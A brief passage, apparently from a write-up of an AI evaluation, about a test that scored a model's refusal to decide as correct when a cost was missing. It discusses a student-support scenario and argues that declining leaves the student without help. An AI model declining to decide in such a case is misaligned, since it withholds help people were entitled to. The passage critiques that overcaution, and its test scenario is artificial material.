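This test always counted declining to decide as correct when a cost was missing, but that is more debatable outside the test. In the student's case, the replacement sentence says that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. A sensible adviser might conclude that 45 minutes of unnecessary support is a much smaller loss than the 1,000 lost when a student drops out, and offer the support. Unless somebody else takes over the decision, a model that declines to decide leaves the student without help, just as if it had decided against offering support.
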